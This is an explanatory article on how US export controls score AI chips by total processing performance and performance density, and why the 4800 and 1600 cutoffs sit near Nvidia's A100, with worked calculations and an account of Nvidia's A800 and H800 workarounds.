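# How the US set the 4800 and 1600 performance cutoffs for AI chip exports

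## How the rule scores a chip

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government licence before sending certain processors to certain countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules. BIS introduced the chip controls in October 2022, targeting China, and rewrote them in October 2023. Since the rewrite, two scores have largely decided which chips need a licence. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic a chip can do per second. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon. The best-known cutoffs are TPP scores of 4800 and 1600.

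Both scores appear in a single entry of the Commerce Control List, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the goods it controls. Each entry has an export control classification number (ECCN), and the one for advanced AI chips is 3A090. When BIS (2023) revised the entry, it justified the control on military grounds, arguing that AI models trained on such chips could improve the design of weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, and make military planning faster and more accurate.

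A chip that requires a licence can still be exported if BIS approves the exporter's application. The decision depends on where the chip is going and who is buying it. Under the October 2023 rule, according to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, BIS would probably refuse a licence to send an H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, to China or to the Saudi subsidiary of Alibaba, a Chinese company. It would probably approve one for the Saudi subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French company. The requirement also covers chips from foreign factories that use American equipment, so it applies to Nvidia's chips, which are made in Taiwan.

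The list of destinations has changed several times. The latest revision took effect on 19 November 2026 and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The revision also deals with Chinese companies that use the chips over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that data centres in third countries could otherwise be used to get around the shipping limits.

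### Why the rule uses a number

Exporters normally classify their own products, and they can do so with a score that anyone can calculate from a data sheet. A list of forbidden product names would go out of date with the next product, and a word like "powerful" would leave exporters to guess. However, chip designers can also calculate the score and aim just below the cutoff.

US export rules used performance scores for computers long before anyone applied such scores to AI. In 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced one of the older scores, composite theoretical performance (CTP), with adjusted peak performance (APP). According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), CTP overstated the scientific power of some machines by as much as a factor of two because it counted operations on short numbers, which even cheap processors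 could by then do in bulk for video and sound. APP counts only operations on long, 64-bit numbers, so it suits the simulation of physical systems but is close to useless for AI, which runs mostly on short numbers. The rules now use APP for the combined performance of many chips in a computer and total processing performance (TPP) for a single chip.

The first version of the AI score, in October 2022, was "bits x TOPS", which multiplied trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Commenters told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the rule never defined "operation" and that the industry had no consistent definition either. A company could halve or double its score by counting operations differently from a competitor. BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and worked with an advisory committee of technical experts to write the definition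 now in force. CSET considers the new measure, TPP, extremely similar to the old one, with more detail to help companies comply. For practical purposes, a TPP score can therefore be compared with the 2022 cutoff as well as the 2023 ones.

### Total processing performance

The full text of the entry, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), gives this formula:

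TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The exporter works this out for each processing unit on the chip and adds up the results.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third: D = A × B + C. Running or training a neural network consists mostly of this step, because the computer multiplies large grids of numbers (matrices), and each entry in the result is a running total of products. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues describe the hardware for it in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). In 2017 Nvidia began adding special circuits called tensor cores to its chips. The first ones multiplied two four-by-four grids of numbers and added a third. The result has 16 entries, each entry takes four multiply-accumulates, and the tensor core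 did all 64 in one tick of the chip's clock.

The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The tensor core of 2017, for example, did 64 multiply-accumulates per tick, or 128 operations. Data sheet figures already include this doubling, so the score can be calculated from them as trillions of operations per second times bit length. Data sheets list trillions of operations per second as TOPS for whole numbers (integers) and TFLOPS for numbers with a fractional part (floating point).

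Bit length is the number of binary digits in each input to the multiplication. If the inputs differ in length, the longer one counts. The length of the running total doesn't count. Tensor cores often multiply 16-bit numbers and keep the total in 32 bits to limit rounding errors, and this counts as a 16-bit operation. Counting it as 32-bit would double the score.

Multiplying by bit length puts operations of different bit lengths on one scale. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data, and designers commonly build chips that do 8-bit operations at twice the rate of 16-bit ones. Multiplying each rate by its bit length then gives the same score. In BIS's example, a chip reaches the 4800 cutoff with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Without this factor, a manufacturer could double or halve a chip's score by choosing which rate to quote from the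 data sheet.

Some chips don't keep to this ratio, so their score varies by format, and BIS counts the highest one. BIS takes the speed from the highest value the manufacturer advertises, not from a laboratory test. A chip rarely reaches its theoretical peak in real work because it spends part of its time waiting for data. How long it waits depends heavily on the speed of its memory and of its links to other chips, neither of which is included in TPP.

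### The A100 and the H100

Two Nvidia chips serve as the usual points of reference. The A100 came out in 2020 and the H100 in 2022.

Nvidia's specifications for the A100 give a speed of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. It is possible to rebuild that figure from the parts. The chip has 432 working tensor cores, each of which does 256 multiply-accumulates per tick, and the clock runs at up to 1.41 billion ticks per second. The product is about 156 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, which is the chip's MacTOPS. Then:

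2 × 156 × 16 = 312 × 16 = 4992

At 8 bits the A100 does 624 trillion operations per second, and 624 × 8 is again 4992. The chip scores far lower in the formats that matter for scientific work. Nvidia lists 19.5 trillion operations per second both for 64-bit arithmetic on the tensor cores, which gives 1248, and for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which gives 624. The rule uses the highest value, so the A100's TPP is 4992.

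The H100 exists in more than one version. The fastest of the original ones, the H100 SXM, plugs into a special socket on a server board and does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989.4 × 16 = 15,830

Rounding the speed to 989 gives a score of 15,824, and people cite both figures. Either way, the H100 scores a little over three times as high as the A100.

### Dense and sparse figures

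The most common mistake in calculating TPP is to use the "sparse" speed from Nvidia's data sheets instead of the "dense" speed, which is the only one that counts. The dense figure is for ordinary matrices, and the sparse figure is for matrices in which at least two of every group of four numbers are zero. Since the A100, introduced in 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip multiplications by zero in matrices with this pattern, which doubles their theoretical speed. This feature, called structured sparsity, is useful because many of the numbers inside a trained neural network can be set to zero without much harm.

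The H100's data sheet shows how easily this goes wrong. Its headline figure for 16-bit arithmetic is 1,979 trillion operations per second, and a footnote explains that this is with sparsity. The correct procedure is to halve it, which gives 989, and to multiply by 16. An explainer on the October 2023 rule, Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*, took the 989 for the sparse figure, halved it a second time and arrived at a TPP of 7,912. That is half the true score. (The number 989 does appear in the data sheet as a sparse figure, but for a different, 32-bit format, which may be where the confusion began.)

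Mistakenly halving the H100's throughput has no legal effect, since the resulting score of 7,912 is still far above 4800, but it makes the H100 look 1.6 times as powerful as the A100 when the real ratio is 3.2. For a chip nearer the cutoff, the same mistake would change whether the rule's cutoff is met. Halving the A100's 312 teraflops, for example, gives a score of 2496, well below 4800.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. For the A100, 624 is both the dense figure at 8 bits and the sparse figure at 16 bits. Multiplying it by 8 gives the correct score, while multiplying it by 16 gives 9,984, double the correct score. The H100's 1,979 is also both its dense 8-bit figure and its sparse 16-bit figure. A TPP score that is off by exactly a factor of two nearly always has one of these causes.

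### Performance density

The second score is a simple division:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and a finished chip may contain one or several. The applicable area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors. In older manufacturing processes, the transistor lies flat in the surface of the silicon. In newer ones, typically those the industry labels 16 nanometres or below, part of it rises above the surface like a fin, which lets the manufacturer fit in more transistors and switch them with less power. Because flat-transistor dies don't count, a designer cannot lower the performance density by adding a cheap die made with an older process beside the processor.

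BIS officials clarified two further points about die area at a November 2023 briefing, which CSET recorded. The whole logic die counts, including its caches, which are blocks of fast memory among the arithmetic circuits. Separate memory stacks do not count, even though they share a package with the processor. Parts of the die that the manufacturer has switched off still count, because the definition covers "all die area". For example, Nvidia builds the A100's die with 128 groups of cores but sells the chip with 108 of them working.

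The A100's die measures 826 square millimetres and the H100's measures 814:

A100: 4992 ÷ 826 = 6.04

H100 SXM: 15,830 ÷ 814 = 19.4

Both dies are about as large as current machines can print in one piece, so the difference in performance density comes almost entirely from speed. A newer manufacturing process and a newer design let Nvidia get more than three times the arithmetic out of a slightly smaller die. For this reason, CSET describes performance density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is.

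Putting two identical dies in one package doubles the TPP but leaves the density unchanged, because the area doubles too. A manufacturer cannot avoid the cutoff by splitting a large processor into pieces that each score below it, because the scores apply at the highest level of assembly, up to and including a circuit board with several chips on it.

Scoring a chip is harder for the factory that makes the die than for the company that designed it. The factory receives a design file, and CSET points out that factories lack the technology to work out TPP or density from such a file, so they have to rely on what the customer tells them. Under a January 2025 rule, the factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is above the upper cutoffs and intended for data centres. One way to overcome this presumption is for a designer accepted by BIS to state both scores. Another is for the factory or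 an approved packaging company to vouch that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November 2026 revision narrowed these options for designers that BIS has not accepted.

### The lines

ECCN 3A090 combines the two scores into four tests. The entry covers a chip that meets any one of them, subject to a condition about data centres.

| Line | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
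| Upper, 3A090.a.1 | 4800 or more | any |
| Upper, 3A090.a.2 | 1600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower, 3A090.b.1 | 2400 to below 4800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Lower, 3A090.b.2 | 1600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

BIS published these numbers in October 2023, and the eCFR, the official online edition of the regulations, still had the same four cutoffs and formulas in late August 2026. The rule treats chips that meet the upper cutoffs more strictly. For data-centre chips that met only a lower cutoff, the 2023 rule allowed exports to China if the seller notified BIS in advance and the government did not object within 25 days.

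The data centre condition exempts many consumer products. A chip that is neither designed nor marketed for data centres comes under the entry only if its TPP is 4800 or more, whatever its density. BIS looks at technical features as well as advertising to decide whether a chip is meant for data centres. CSET gives the example of a socket for high-speed connections, which suggests data centre use. Two cards with the same processor, one for gamers and one for servers, can therefore have the same scores but a different legal status.

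The A100 and the H100 are both data-centre chips, and both meet the rule's two upper thresholds, 4800 for total processing performance and 5.92 for performance density. The H100 exceeds both by a wide margin. The A100 exceeds the first by 192 and the second by 0.12.

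## 2022: the first line is drawn just below the Nvidia A100

### The letter to Nvidia

Officials almost certainly derived the 4800 cutoff from the A100, which is why the chip exceeds it by so little. On 26 August 2022, six weeks before BIS published any numbers, the US government told Nvidia in a letter that some of its chips now needed an export licence. Nvidia disclosed this in a filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator. WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022) quotes the filing at length.

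The requirement took effect immediately for exports to China, including Hong Kong, and to Russia. It covered the A100, the H100, the A100X (an A100 combined with a network processor) and any system containing these chips, such as Nvidia's DGX servers. It also covered future Nvidia chips whose peak performance and chip-to-chip speed both reached "thresholds that are roughly equivalent to the A100".

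This phrase is the most direct evidence that the A100 was the reference chip, the existing product whose specifications determined the cutoff. Nvidia also needed a licence for the H100, but a future chip only had to match the A100 to need one. However, the phrase comes from Nvidia's summary rather than the government's text, and "roughly" doesn't specify whether the cutoff was above or below the A100.

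An Nvidia spokesperson told CNBC that the only current products the requirement affected were the A100, the H100 and systems containing them, according to a report reposted on Tencent Cloud. Nvidia still warned that it might lose about $400 million in sales to China that quarter, out of expected revenue of $5.9 billion. The requirement also covered technology for developing the chips, so Nvidia feared delays to the H100. The government soon allowed that work to continue, according to an update to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*.

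The Commerce Department sent a similar letter to AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor. The government was about to apply a performance threshold to every chip designer in the world, but observers at first assumed that the restrictions applied only to these two companies and their existing chips. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described this confusion in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published that October.

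### The two conditions

BIS published the general rule on 7 October 2022, and the first version of ECCN 3A090 took effect two weeks later. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

- a score of 4800 or more, which BIS then wrote as "bits x TOPS"
- a link bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second or more, adding up both directions and all of the chip's connections except those to its working memory

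Both numbers match the A100's data sheet. Rounding the chip's 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second down to 300 trillion gives a score of 4800, about 4% below its actual score of 4992.

The second condition matches the A100 even more closely. The chip has twelve fast links to other chips, called NVLink, and each carries 25 gigabytes per second in each direction, for a total of 12 × 50 = 600 gigabytes per second. (Its ordinary connection to the host computer adds about 64 more, as the rule counts it.) Two matches with the same chip, six weeks after Nvidia reported that the government was using that chip as its benchmark, are hard to explain as coincidence.

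The 4% margin looks more like a result of rounding than a deliberate safety buffer, and it would have given little protection. Nvidia could have brought the A100 under 4800 by lowering its clock from 1.41 to 1.35 billion ticks per second, which few customers would have noticed. Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, a manufacturer could also avoid the rule by slowing only the links, as Nvidia did with its A800 and H800.

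In 2022, BIS defined the bit length of an operation as the highest bit length of any input *or output*. Because the A100's tensor cores can produce 32-bit results, a literal reading doubles its score to 9,984, about twice the 4800 cutoff instead of just above it. Officials probably did not intend this, since the letter refers to thresholds equivalent to the A100. The October 2023 definition removed the problem.

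### Which chips the line caught

The H100 was far above both cutoffs. Its score of 15,830 is 3.3 times the 4800 cutoff, and its links run at 900 gigabytes per second, according to Converge Digest. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, was well below both cutoffs.

AMD's chips provide a separate test, since the letter to Nvidia gives no hint of where they would fall. AMD's specifications list 362.1 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the MI250 and 184.6 trillion for the older MI100:

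MI250: 362.1 × 16 = 5,794

MI100: 184.6 × 16 = 2,954

The MI250 was about 21% above the line, and the MI100 was about 38% below it. The MI100's links were also too slow to meet the second condition. When news of the letters broke, TechPowerUp listed both the MI100 and the "MI200" among the restricted products, but the October cutoffs did not cover the MI100. They covered only part of the MI200 series, because the smaller MI210 scores 2,896.

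| Chip | Introduced | Score | Score ÷ 4800 | Chip-to-chip links, GB/s | Licence needed for China, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 2,000 | 0.42 | 300 | No |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 1.04 | 600 | Yes |
| AMD MI100 | 2020 | 2,954 | 0.62 | 276 | No |
| AMD MI250 | 2021 | 5,794 | 1.21 | up to 800 | Yes |
| AMD MI210 | 2022 | 2,896 | 0.60 | up to 300 | No |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 2022 | 15,830 | 3.30 | 900 | Yes |

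This list has a wide gap between the MI100 and the A100. A cutoff of 3500 or 4000 would have caught the same chips as 4800. The exact number mattered only for chips that companies had yet to design, and BIS chose a value near the top of the gap. A new chip could therefore come very close to the A100 and still need no licence.

Another weakness of the 2022 rule was that it ignored chip size, so it treated the MI210 and MI250 differently even though they used the same silicon. The MI210 contains one processor die and the MI250 contains two of the same design, so the MI250 scores about twice as high. A Chinese buyer who could not get an MI250 could order two MI210s and have the same theoretical arithmetic speed, though with slower connections between the dies.

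### Why link bandwidth was a condition

A large AI model is too big to train on one chip, so developers divide the work among hundreds or thousands. These chips constantly exchange intermediate results, and slow connections leave the processors idle. According to Allen's CSIS paper, the White House set the second condition, very fast connections, because it was trying to restrict chips meant for data centres and supercomputers. China could still buy powerful chips that work alone in a single machine, such as a games console.

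Without this condition, BIS would have restricted Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, from the start. The card went on sale the same month the rule came out and scores about 5,285, more than the A100. But it has no NVLink, and its connection to the host computer carries only about a tenth of the required 600 gigabytes per second.

### The reasons BIS gave

In the preamble to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the controls by saying that China's military and security services were using advanced computing for military planning and to run autonomous equipment for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It said they were also using it to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to monitor Chinese citizens. BIS cited military planning again in 2023. It added in the 2022 preamble that China was quickly developing exascale supercomputers,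 which perform at least a billion billion operations per second, and had announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030.

None of these reasons explains why BIS set the cutoff at 4800. A chip scoring 4700 can also help simulate a missile, and engineers designed nuclear weapons on computers far weaker than an A100. BIS did not mention the A100 in the preamble or explain how it arrived at 4800 or 600. It asked the public whether "a broader or different scope of control" would be better.

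In an interview, *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (Schneider and Zhang, 2022), the former BIS official Kevin Wolf explained why controls of this kind are less directly tied to weapons. Traditional export controls apply to features with an identifiable military purpose, such as resistance to radiation or a frequency that military radar uses. The October rule goes several steps further back in the supply chain. Modern weapons need advanced computing, which needs advanced chips, which in turn need special factory equipment. Wolf acknowledged that the overwhelming majority of uses for the restricted items are commercial. Engineers can derive a cutoff for a radar part from the weapon, but they can't do this for a general-purpose chip, so it is natural that officials took a number from a product on the market.

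The same rule set a much lower cutoff for Iran, Syria and North Korea. BIS required licences to send them chips that do at least 8 trillion operations per second or have a link bandwidth of at least 150 gigabytes per second. China could still buy these chips for most purposes, but BIS restricted their use in Chinese supercomputers. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations per second, or twice as many 32-bit operations, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. About 5,100 A100s would reach the 64-bit figure. Because of the supercomputer control, the chip cutoff did not have to cover every possible military use by itself.

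The rule covered all buyers in China because earlier attempts to single out the military had failed. In 2015 the US stopped Intel from selling its fastest Xeon processors to military supercomputer centres, including China's National University of Defense Technology. According to Allen's CSIS paper, the university obtained the chips through shell companies and kept building leading supercomputers with them. Once the government stopped trying to separate military customers from civilian ones, it needed a numerical cutoff to decide which chips to restrict.

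### "As large of a lead as possible"

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the rule came out, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced a change in the purpose of export controls (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said that the US had previously used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

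Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council made the same point at an event on 30 September, when he spoke of extending "absolute advantage" (Brookings, *Global China*, 2022). Under the older policy, Allen said in The Wire China's *The AI Lockout* (2023), the US sold China technology that helped the Chinese chip industry advance, while making sure that America kept a comparative advantage.

A sliding scale would raise the cutoff as technology improves, but Sullivan's policy gives no reason to raise it. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, confirmed this on 27 October 2022 at a Center for a New American Security event, transcribed as *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). Paul Scharre, a researcher at the center, asked whether the restriction would move as today's cutting-edge chips became old or stay fixed. Estevez called it a floor and said he expected "to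 be standing on that floor". Two weeks earlier, Allen had also concluded that the administration meant to hold the benchmarks constant, so the gap between China and the rest of the world would grow.

In late 2022 Nvidia's newest generation was the H100, preceded by the A100 and, before that, the V100. A sliding cutoff that kept the US two generations ahead would have allowed China to buy the V100 but not the A100. A cutoff of 4800 does the same, so its position in 2022 was consistent with either a sliding or a fixed cutoff. The two policies diverged only with the next generation, the B200, which Nvidia announced in 2024 and which scores about 36,000. A sliding cutoff would then have risen above the A100's score and allowed its sale to China. The fixed cutoff stayed at 4800, and the best American chip went from 3.3 times the cutoff to 7.5 times.

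A fixed line becomes harder to justify over time, because more ordinary products cross it. It also achieves little once the buyer can get equivalent chips elsewhere. Estevez himself said that stopping an American company from shipping something available worldwide does nothing for security. Critics of the letters to Nvidia and AMD had already argued that the restrictions would backfire by giving Chinese chip designers the customers and revenue they needed to catch up. Allen accepted this reasoning but considered it an objection to only half of the policy, because the October rule also restricted the factory equipment China would need to make such chips itself, namely equipment for logic chips at 16 nanometres or below.

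That barrier turned out to be weaker than planned. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts that in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. The phone proved that the factory restrictions had not kept China at 14 nanometres, the level SMIC had reached when the rule came out. The A100 is also a 7-nanometre chip, but it is much larger and harder to produce than a phone processor, so the phone did not prove that SMIC could supply data centres in quantity.

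### Why the A100 and not the H100

The simplest explanation for choosing a chip from 2020 is that the H100 was barely on sale. Nvidia began shipping it during the quarter that ended on 30 October 2022, according to its *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results*. A cutoff just below the H100, at 15,000 for example, would have restricted a chip that Chinese companies did not yet have, while letting them keep buying the A100 without limit.

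Allen's account of the policy's aim also supports a line at the A100. He argued in the CSIS paper that the US did not want China to have advanced AI computing facilities at all. Three or four A100s have the same theoretical speed as one H100, so Chinese companies could have built such facilities with A100s by using more chips and electricity. But this argument alone doesn't explain why the line wasn't lower. Two or three V100s equal one A100, so the same reasoning would support restricting the V100 too.

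The most likely reason the line wasn't set lower is that BIS wanted to leave most trade alone. Estevez told the CNAS audience that BIS had targeted only the "highest end subset" of the semiconductor business. Allen also observed that the benchmarks affected only a small part of chip demand. The A100 was the least powerful chip in this top group, at least among Nvidia's.

Chinese chip designers gave officials another reason to set the line below the H100. Estevez explained that the rule covered foreign factories, so a Chinese company could no longer have TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's chips, produce a restricted design. Allen judged that some Chinese designers were already "not far off" the threshold. If the line had been set at the H100, they could have ordered chips as good as the A100 from Taiwan and sold them in place of Nvidia's.

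## October 2023: a score of 4800 becomes enough by itself

### The A800 and the H800

One month after the October 2022 rule came out, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering the A800 in China as a replacement for the A100. The A800 does AI arithmetic at the same speed as the A100, so it has the same score of 4992. But Nvidia reduced the speed of its links to other chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The slower links didn't meet the rule's link condition, so the A800 needed no licence.

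Lee (2022), in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, found the A800 in products on the websites of two major Chinese server makers. One of those products had previously used the A100. Nvidia told Lee that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that customers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit. This mattered because an analyst who saw the specifications thought the A800 was simply a repackaged A100, and a buyer who could switch the missing links back on would have had a restricted chip.

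In March 2023, Nvidia announced the H800, a version of the H100 for China. According to a Reuters report carried by the Taipei Times (2023), its links run at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. Nvidia also cut the chip's speed in 64-bit arithmetic, but this affects neither AI training nor the score. So the H800 kept the H100's score, and Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence.

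Nvidia even left itself some room. The rule also counted a chip's connection to its host computer, which runs at 64 gigabytes per second on the A800 and 128 on the H800, according to *FlexLink* (2025). Each NVLink connection adds 50, and 400 corresponds to eight of them. The A800 could have had ten and the H800 nine:

A800: 10 × 50 + 64 = 564

H800: 9 × 50 + 128 = 578

Both totals are still below 600.

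Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of the two chips to China before the US changed the rule, according to the semiconductor analysts Patel, Xie and colleagues in *Wafer Wars* (2023).

### How much slower the chips were

Slower links lengthen only the part of training when chips wait for data from each other. Naveen Rao, head of MosaicML, a start-up that helped companies train models on limited hardware, estimated in the Reuters report that the H800's links would slow a system by 10 to 30%.

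It is possible to work out what this estimate implies. Suppose that an H100 system spends a share *f* of its time waiting for these links. The H800 takes 900 ÷ 400 = 2.25 times as long to move the same data, so the total training time becomes:

(1 − f) + 2.25f = 1 + 1.25f

If training takes 10 to 30% longer, *f*, the share of training time spent waiting on the links, is between 8% and 24%. The A800's links take only 1.5 times as long as the A100's to move the same data, so with the same waiting shares, training on the A800 would take 4 to 12% longer.

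This calculation assumes that programmers change nothing, but Rao said there were ways to get around the limit "algorithmically" and didn't expect it to be a real barrier for something like ten years. One reason is that NVLink mostly connects chips within a server, and the connections between servers are far slower. *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (2021) calculates that, to avoid waiting for data, an A100 must do about 480 operations for each byte it exchanges over NVLink and about 5,800 for each byte over a typical network connection between servers. Slowing NVLink to 400 gigabytes per second raises the first number to about 730, still only about an eighth of the second. Developers of large models had already learned to divide up the work so that little data crosses the slow connections, and they could use some of the same methods inside the server.

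Programmers can also recover some of the lost speed. The software in *FlexLink* increases effective bandwidth by 27% by sending part of the traffic through the host connection and the network card, which often sit idle while NVLink is saturated. The method suits the H800 especially well because its host connection runs at 32% of its NVLink speed, compared with 14% for the H100.

Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, estimated that H800 systems would still cut the training time of its largest AI model from 11 days on its previous systems to four. One industry source thought that training on the slower chips might cost $20 million instead of $10 million in a bad case, and that Alibaba or Baidu could afford this. These are estimates that Reuters collected in May 2023, before Nvidia had shipped the H800 in high volumes.

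Nvidia defended itself by saying the rule forced it to make "products with an expanding gap between the two markets". Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, said the gap would grow quickly because the computing needed for training was doubling every six to 12 months. This argument is partly right. If arithmetic gets faster while links stay below 600 gigabytes per second, each generation of chips will spend more of its time waiting for data. By the same measure as above, an H100 needs to do about 1,000 operations per byte exchanged and an H800 about 2,300. But the 2022 rule didn't limit the arithmetic speed of chips with slow links, so China could still buy a faster chip with every generation. The H800 was already far more powerful than the A100 that officials had used to set the threshold.

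### BIS drops the link condition

On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the revised rule. In the preamble, BIS said it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 controls offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled chips. It attributed its reassessment to public reporting, comments on the rule and the intelligence community. BIS didn't name the chips or publish test results, but CSET links the statement to the chips Nvidia had designed for China. Rao's estimate of a 10 to 30% slowdown is roughly consistent with "nearly comparable".

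In its press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it had removed "interconnect bandwidth" as a parameter and kept the "preexisting performance threshold". The threshold stayed at 4800, but a chip that reached it now came under the rule regardless of the speed of its links.

BIS also says the opposite in the preamble. When a commenter asked how to calculate link bandwidth, BIS replied that it "retains this parameter" in the revised entry, but the revised entry has no such parameter. The reply may be left over from an earlier draft. If so, officials decided to drop the bandwidth condition fairly late.

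### What BIS could have done instead

BIS published no comparison of the alternatives, but the chips then on sale give a good idea of how each would have worked.

The Commerce Department could have lowered the link limit. A limit of 400 gigabytes per second would have caught both the A800 and the H800, but Nvidia would presumably have cut the links again. Deeper cuts slow training more, though. The 2022 rule already used a limit of 150 for Iran, Syria and North Korea, and at that speed an H100's links would take six times as long to move the same data. If chips spend as much time waiting for data as Rao's estimate implies, training would take 40 to 120% longer, unless programmers found a way around the slower links. A low enough limit might therefore have worked against weakened versions of the H100.

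Lowering the bandwidth limit would not have worked against the L40S, a data-centre card that Nvidia launched in August 2023. The L40S scores more than the A100 but has no NVLink, so it exchanges data through its host connection, at about 64 gigabytes per second. To cover it, BIS would have had to lower the limit to 64, a speed that ordinary graphics cards also reach. The condition would then no longer have separated data-centre chips from the rest, which was its original purpose.

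Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads and writes its own memory, would have been a more interesting replacement. The A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory reaches 2,039 gigabytes per second, and Nvidia didn't slow the memory in the equivalent A800. The L40S reaches 864 and the RTX 4090, a gaming card, about 1,008. If BIS had required a licence for chips with both a score of at least 4800 and a memory bandwidth of at least 1,500 gigabytes per second, the rule would have covered the A800 and H800 but not the L40S or RTX 4090. But Nvidia could then have reduced memory bandwidth to avoid the rule. Slower memory is a serious handicap, though how serious depends on the task.

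Changing the 4800 cutoff would have achieved nothing while the link condition remained, because the A800 and the H800 were exempt due to their links, not their scores. Once BIS removed that condition, raising the cutoff above the A100's score of 4992 would have exempted that chip.

The basic weakness of the 2022 rule was that it covered only chips that met every condition on a list, so a designer could avoid it by failing whichever condition reduced performance the least. Adding conditions makes such a rule easier to avoid. After the 2023 rule removed one, designers of data-centre chips could avoid it only by reducing arithmetic speed, which is what customers are paying for.

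BIS was still interested in limiting communication between chips. In the same rule, it asked for ideas on how to exempt chips that could not work together in large numbers. Its example was a set of up to 256 AI chips that communicate quickly with each other but exchange no more than 1 gigabyte per second with anything outside the set, in at least one direction. Each device would use a secret key stored in tamper-proof hardware to produce a cryptographic signature proving that it belonged to the set. Such a system could train small and medium-sized models but not the largest ones. The limit would apply to the whole set and would be far stricter than the earlier limit of 600 gigabytes per second for each chip.

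### The comments and the technical committee

BIS received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule and summarised them under 78 topics. Six of these topics concern the chip entry, ECCN 3A090, and all six are about how to apply it, not whether 4800 was the right level. Commenters complained that the word "operation" was undefined, and asked how to measure link speed and whether the entry covered routers. BIS answered that it had never meant to control telecommunications equipment. One commenter pointed out that programmable chips cannot calculate or communicate until somebody configures them, so their theoretical performance is unclear.

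BIS consulted its technical advisory committees before the 2022 rule, but said that national security concerns required it to act quickly. It worked with them much more extensively afterwards. BIS and the Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee considered publishing a practical guide to the old calculation, but decided to simplify the text of the entry instead. The committee's known contribution is therefore to the TPP formula, and the published responses don't indicate that it chose the cutoff. The press release attributes the removal of the link condition to public comments, technological developments, and BIS's own analysis of the 2022 rule. Removing the condition also meant that BIS no longer had to settle how to measure link speed.

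BIS left the floor unchanged in 2023, but in reply to another comment it acknowledged that its control parameters "over time may need to be reevaluated". This position was slightly less firm than that of Estevez, who had described a fixed floor a year earlier.

### What the score alone caught

On the day of the announcement, Nvidia (2023) told investors that the new rule covered the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090, among other products. All of them score at least 4800 except the L40, which scores about 2,900 and came under the rule because of its performance density.

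The scores of the main chips above 4800 follow from the manufacturers' specifications for dense arithmetic:

| Chip | Calculation | Score | Chip-to-chip links, GB/s | Licence for China under the 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| Nvidia A800 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 330.3 × 16 | 5,285 | none (host connection only) | No |
| Nvidia L40S | 733 × 8 | 5,864 | none (host connection only) | No |
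| AMD MI250X | 383 × 16 | 6,128 | up to 800 | Yes |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 865 × 8 | 6,920 | 600 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 989.4 × 16 | 15,830 | 900 | Yes |
| Nvidia H800 SXM | 989.4 × 16 | 15,830 | 400 | No |

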